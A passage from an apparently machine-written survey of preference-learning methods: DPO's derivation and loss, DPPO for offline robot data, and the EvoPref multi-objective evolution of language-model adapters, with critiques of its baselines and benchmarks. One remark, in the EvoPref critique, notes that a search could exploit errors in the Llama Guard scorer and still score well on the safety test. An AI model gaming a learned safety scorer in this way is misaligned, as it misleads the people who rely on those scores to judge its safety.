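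Surrogates reduce the number of evaluations that direct search needs by a modest factor, but that number still depends on how many parameters the policy has. A surrogate trained on one set of parameters also can't be reused for a policy with a different structure.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model from language-model training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective of ordinary RLHF, reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the best policy is

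$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

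$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives each response an implied reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which the language model can calculate. Training then minimises the usual loss for comparisons:

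$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E} \big[ \log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) \big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implied rewards of $y_w$, the response the person preferred, and $y_l$, the other response. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of $y_w$ and halved that of $y_l$. The difference in reward is $0.1 \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, so the implied chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is 53%. For a 73% chance, training would have to multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 22,000 instead of 4.

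DPO isn't black-box search, because it follows the gradient of this loss:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta \, \mathbb{E} \big[ \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \left( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right) \big]$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other and gives more weight to pairs that the policy gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

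DPO also uses a preference model, since it fits the reward function $\hat r$ with the Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the form of $\hat r$ can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. This constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

To see the equivalence in the handover example, suppose the robot's policy draws speed and height independently from normal distributions with variance 1 and means given by $\theta$, and the reference policy has mean zero. The difference in $\hat r$ between two handovers is then $\beta\,\theta \cdot d$, where $d$ is the difference in their parameters. This is the linear reward model with weights $w = \beta\theta$. With $\beta = 1$ and the same penalty on large weights, DPO moves the mean to (1.06, 0.50), the same result as the reward model with the KL penalty.

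Without the penalty on large weights, $\theta$ would grow without limit, as the reward model's weights would. The KL penalty in the original objective doesn't prevent this, because it limits how far the policy moves for a given reward, but the implied reward can keep growing.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as simpler and more stable than RLHF.

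DPO removes the reinforcement learning loop and the need to generate responses during training. It keeps the assumption about how people choose. In its standard form, it also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so no one judges the new responses that the trained policy favours. Online versions collect new comparisons, but one such version did no better overall than a reward model with PPO in Zhang and Ying's grid-world test.

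### Staying close to the better clip

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, applied a related idea to robots that learn from stored recordings. Their method, DPPO, measures the distance $d(\pi, \tau)$ between a policy and a clip as the average difference between the actions the policy would take and those in the clip. If a person prefers $\tau_w$ to $\tau_l$, the policy's score for that pair is

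$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi, \tau_w)}}{e^{-d(\pi, \tau_w)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi, \tau_l)}}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Suppose the action is a single speed, and the person prefers a clip with speed 0.6 to one with speed 0.2. If $\lambda$ were 1, every speed above 0.6 would get the same score, because going faster would increase the distance to both clips by the same amount. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the score peaks at 0.6. A linear reward model trained on the same answer would keep increasing the reward as the speed rises. DPPO is therefore less likely to lead to untested behaviour, but it also does little to push the policy to improve on the best recordings.

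Despite the title, the method learns a model of the judge. People labelled only 100 to 500 pairs per task, so An and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions to label many more pairs. The network compares clips rather than scoring each one, so it isn't a reward model, but its errors can still mislead the policy.

For each group of tasks, the table compares DPPO with the better of two reward-model methods and the better of two methods that received the true reward. Higher scores are better, and each score is an average over five runs per task.

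| Tasks | DPPO | Best with learned reward | Best with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, six data sets | 78.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, two data sets | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen tasks, two data sets | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

DPPO's results also varied much less between runs on many tasks. DPPO scored slightly below a reward-model method on three of the six walking and running data sets. Its largest gain was on the pen task, where the robot hand has 24 degrees of freedom. An and colleagues suggest that the other methods struggled to estimate the value of actions with so many dimensions. If so, DPPO's advantage comes partly from avoiding standard reinforcement learning and not only from avoiding a reward model. That would also explain how it beat methods that had the true reward.

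DPPO removes a common source of error, the step of turning comparisons into a reward for each moment. But it still depends on old data and, as An and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't account for mistakes in people's labels.

### Evolving many language models at once

A single reward can hide disagreement between judges. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of language models with different strengths instead of combining everything into one score. Each candidate is a low-rank adapter for Mistral-7B. EvoPref changes all of the adapter's weights, whereas ESSA used CMA-ES to adjust only the singular values of its adapters.

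The program scores each adapter on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. When choosing which adapters survive, it gives priority to those that no other adapter beats on all three goals at once, with a preference for those unlike their neighbours. An archive divides the possible scores into 1,000 cells and keeps one strong adapter per occupied cell. The program creates new candidates by randomly changing adapters and by mixing them.

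EvoPref is an evolution strategy on learned scores, not direct search on human rankings, because no person judges anything during the search. A reward model scores helpfulness, a safety classifier called Llama Guard scores harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA test measure honesty. People could hardly replace these scorers, since 32 adapters answering 256 prompts in each of 50 iterations produce 409,600 responses. Judging them at ten seconds each would take about 1,140 hours.

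Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with DPO, three related gradient methods including ORPO, and several evolutionary methods. They gave each method 48 GPU-hours and repeated the experiment 30 times. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups with accuracy above 60%. RewardBench tests agreement with recorded preferences.

| Method | Coverage | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 75.0% |
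| Random search | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| CMA-ES on a weighted sum of the goals | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| SMS-EMOA, another multi-goal method | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 75.5% |

The difference in coverage between EvoPref and ORPO is too large and consistent to be chance, but it doesn't show that evolution is a better optimiser than gradient descent. EvoPref returns more than 100 models, while DPO and ORPO return one each. A large collection has more ways to suit different prompts, and most of the advantage disappears without the archive. A fairer test would also train a collection of models with different goals by gradient descent. Random search covered more groups than DPO, so high coverage alone isn't strong evidence of good training.

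Another problem with the CMA-ES comparison is that the baseline can't have been standard CMA-ES, which uses a full covariance matrix. Adapters of this size have about 7 million weights, so the matrix would have more than 20 trillion entries.

EvoPref's gains in quality are small, and two of the tests overlap with its training. The 100 honesty questions used in training are part of TruthfulQA, the test on which EvoPref scored 53.3% and ORPO 51.5%. Llama Guard was used both in training and to score the final safety test, where EvoPref produced safe responses 91.2% of the time and ORPO 89.7%. A search that exploited errors in Llama Guard would therefore do well on that test too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these scorers are imperfect and that they didn't test the models with people.

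Their theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. They say their formula for expected coverage predicts about 80% with their settings, close to the measured result, but with the values they list, it gives $1 - e^{-1600/4000}$, or about 33%.

With EvoPref, an operator does not have to settle on one compromise between goals before training, and can choose a cautious adapter for one use and a more forthcoming one for another. But that choice is only as reliable as the learned scores it is based on, and the method still needs far more evaluations than people could provide.
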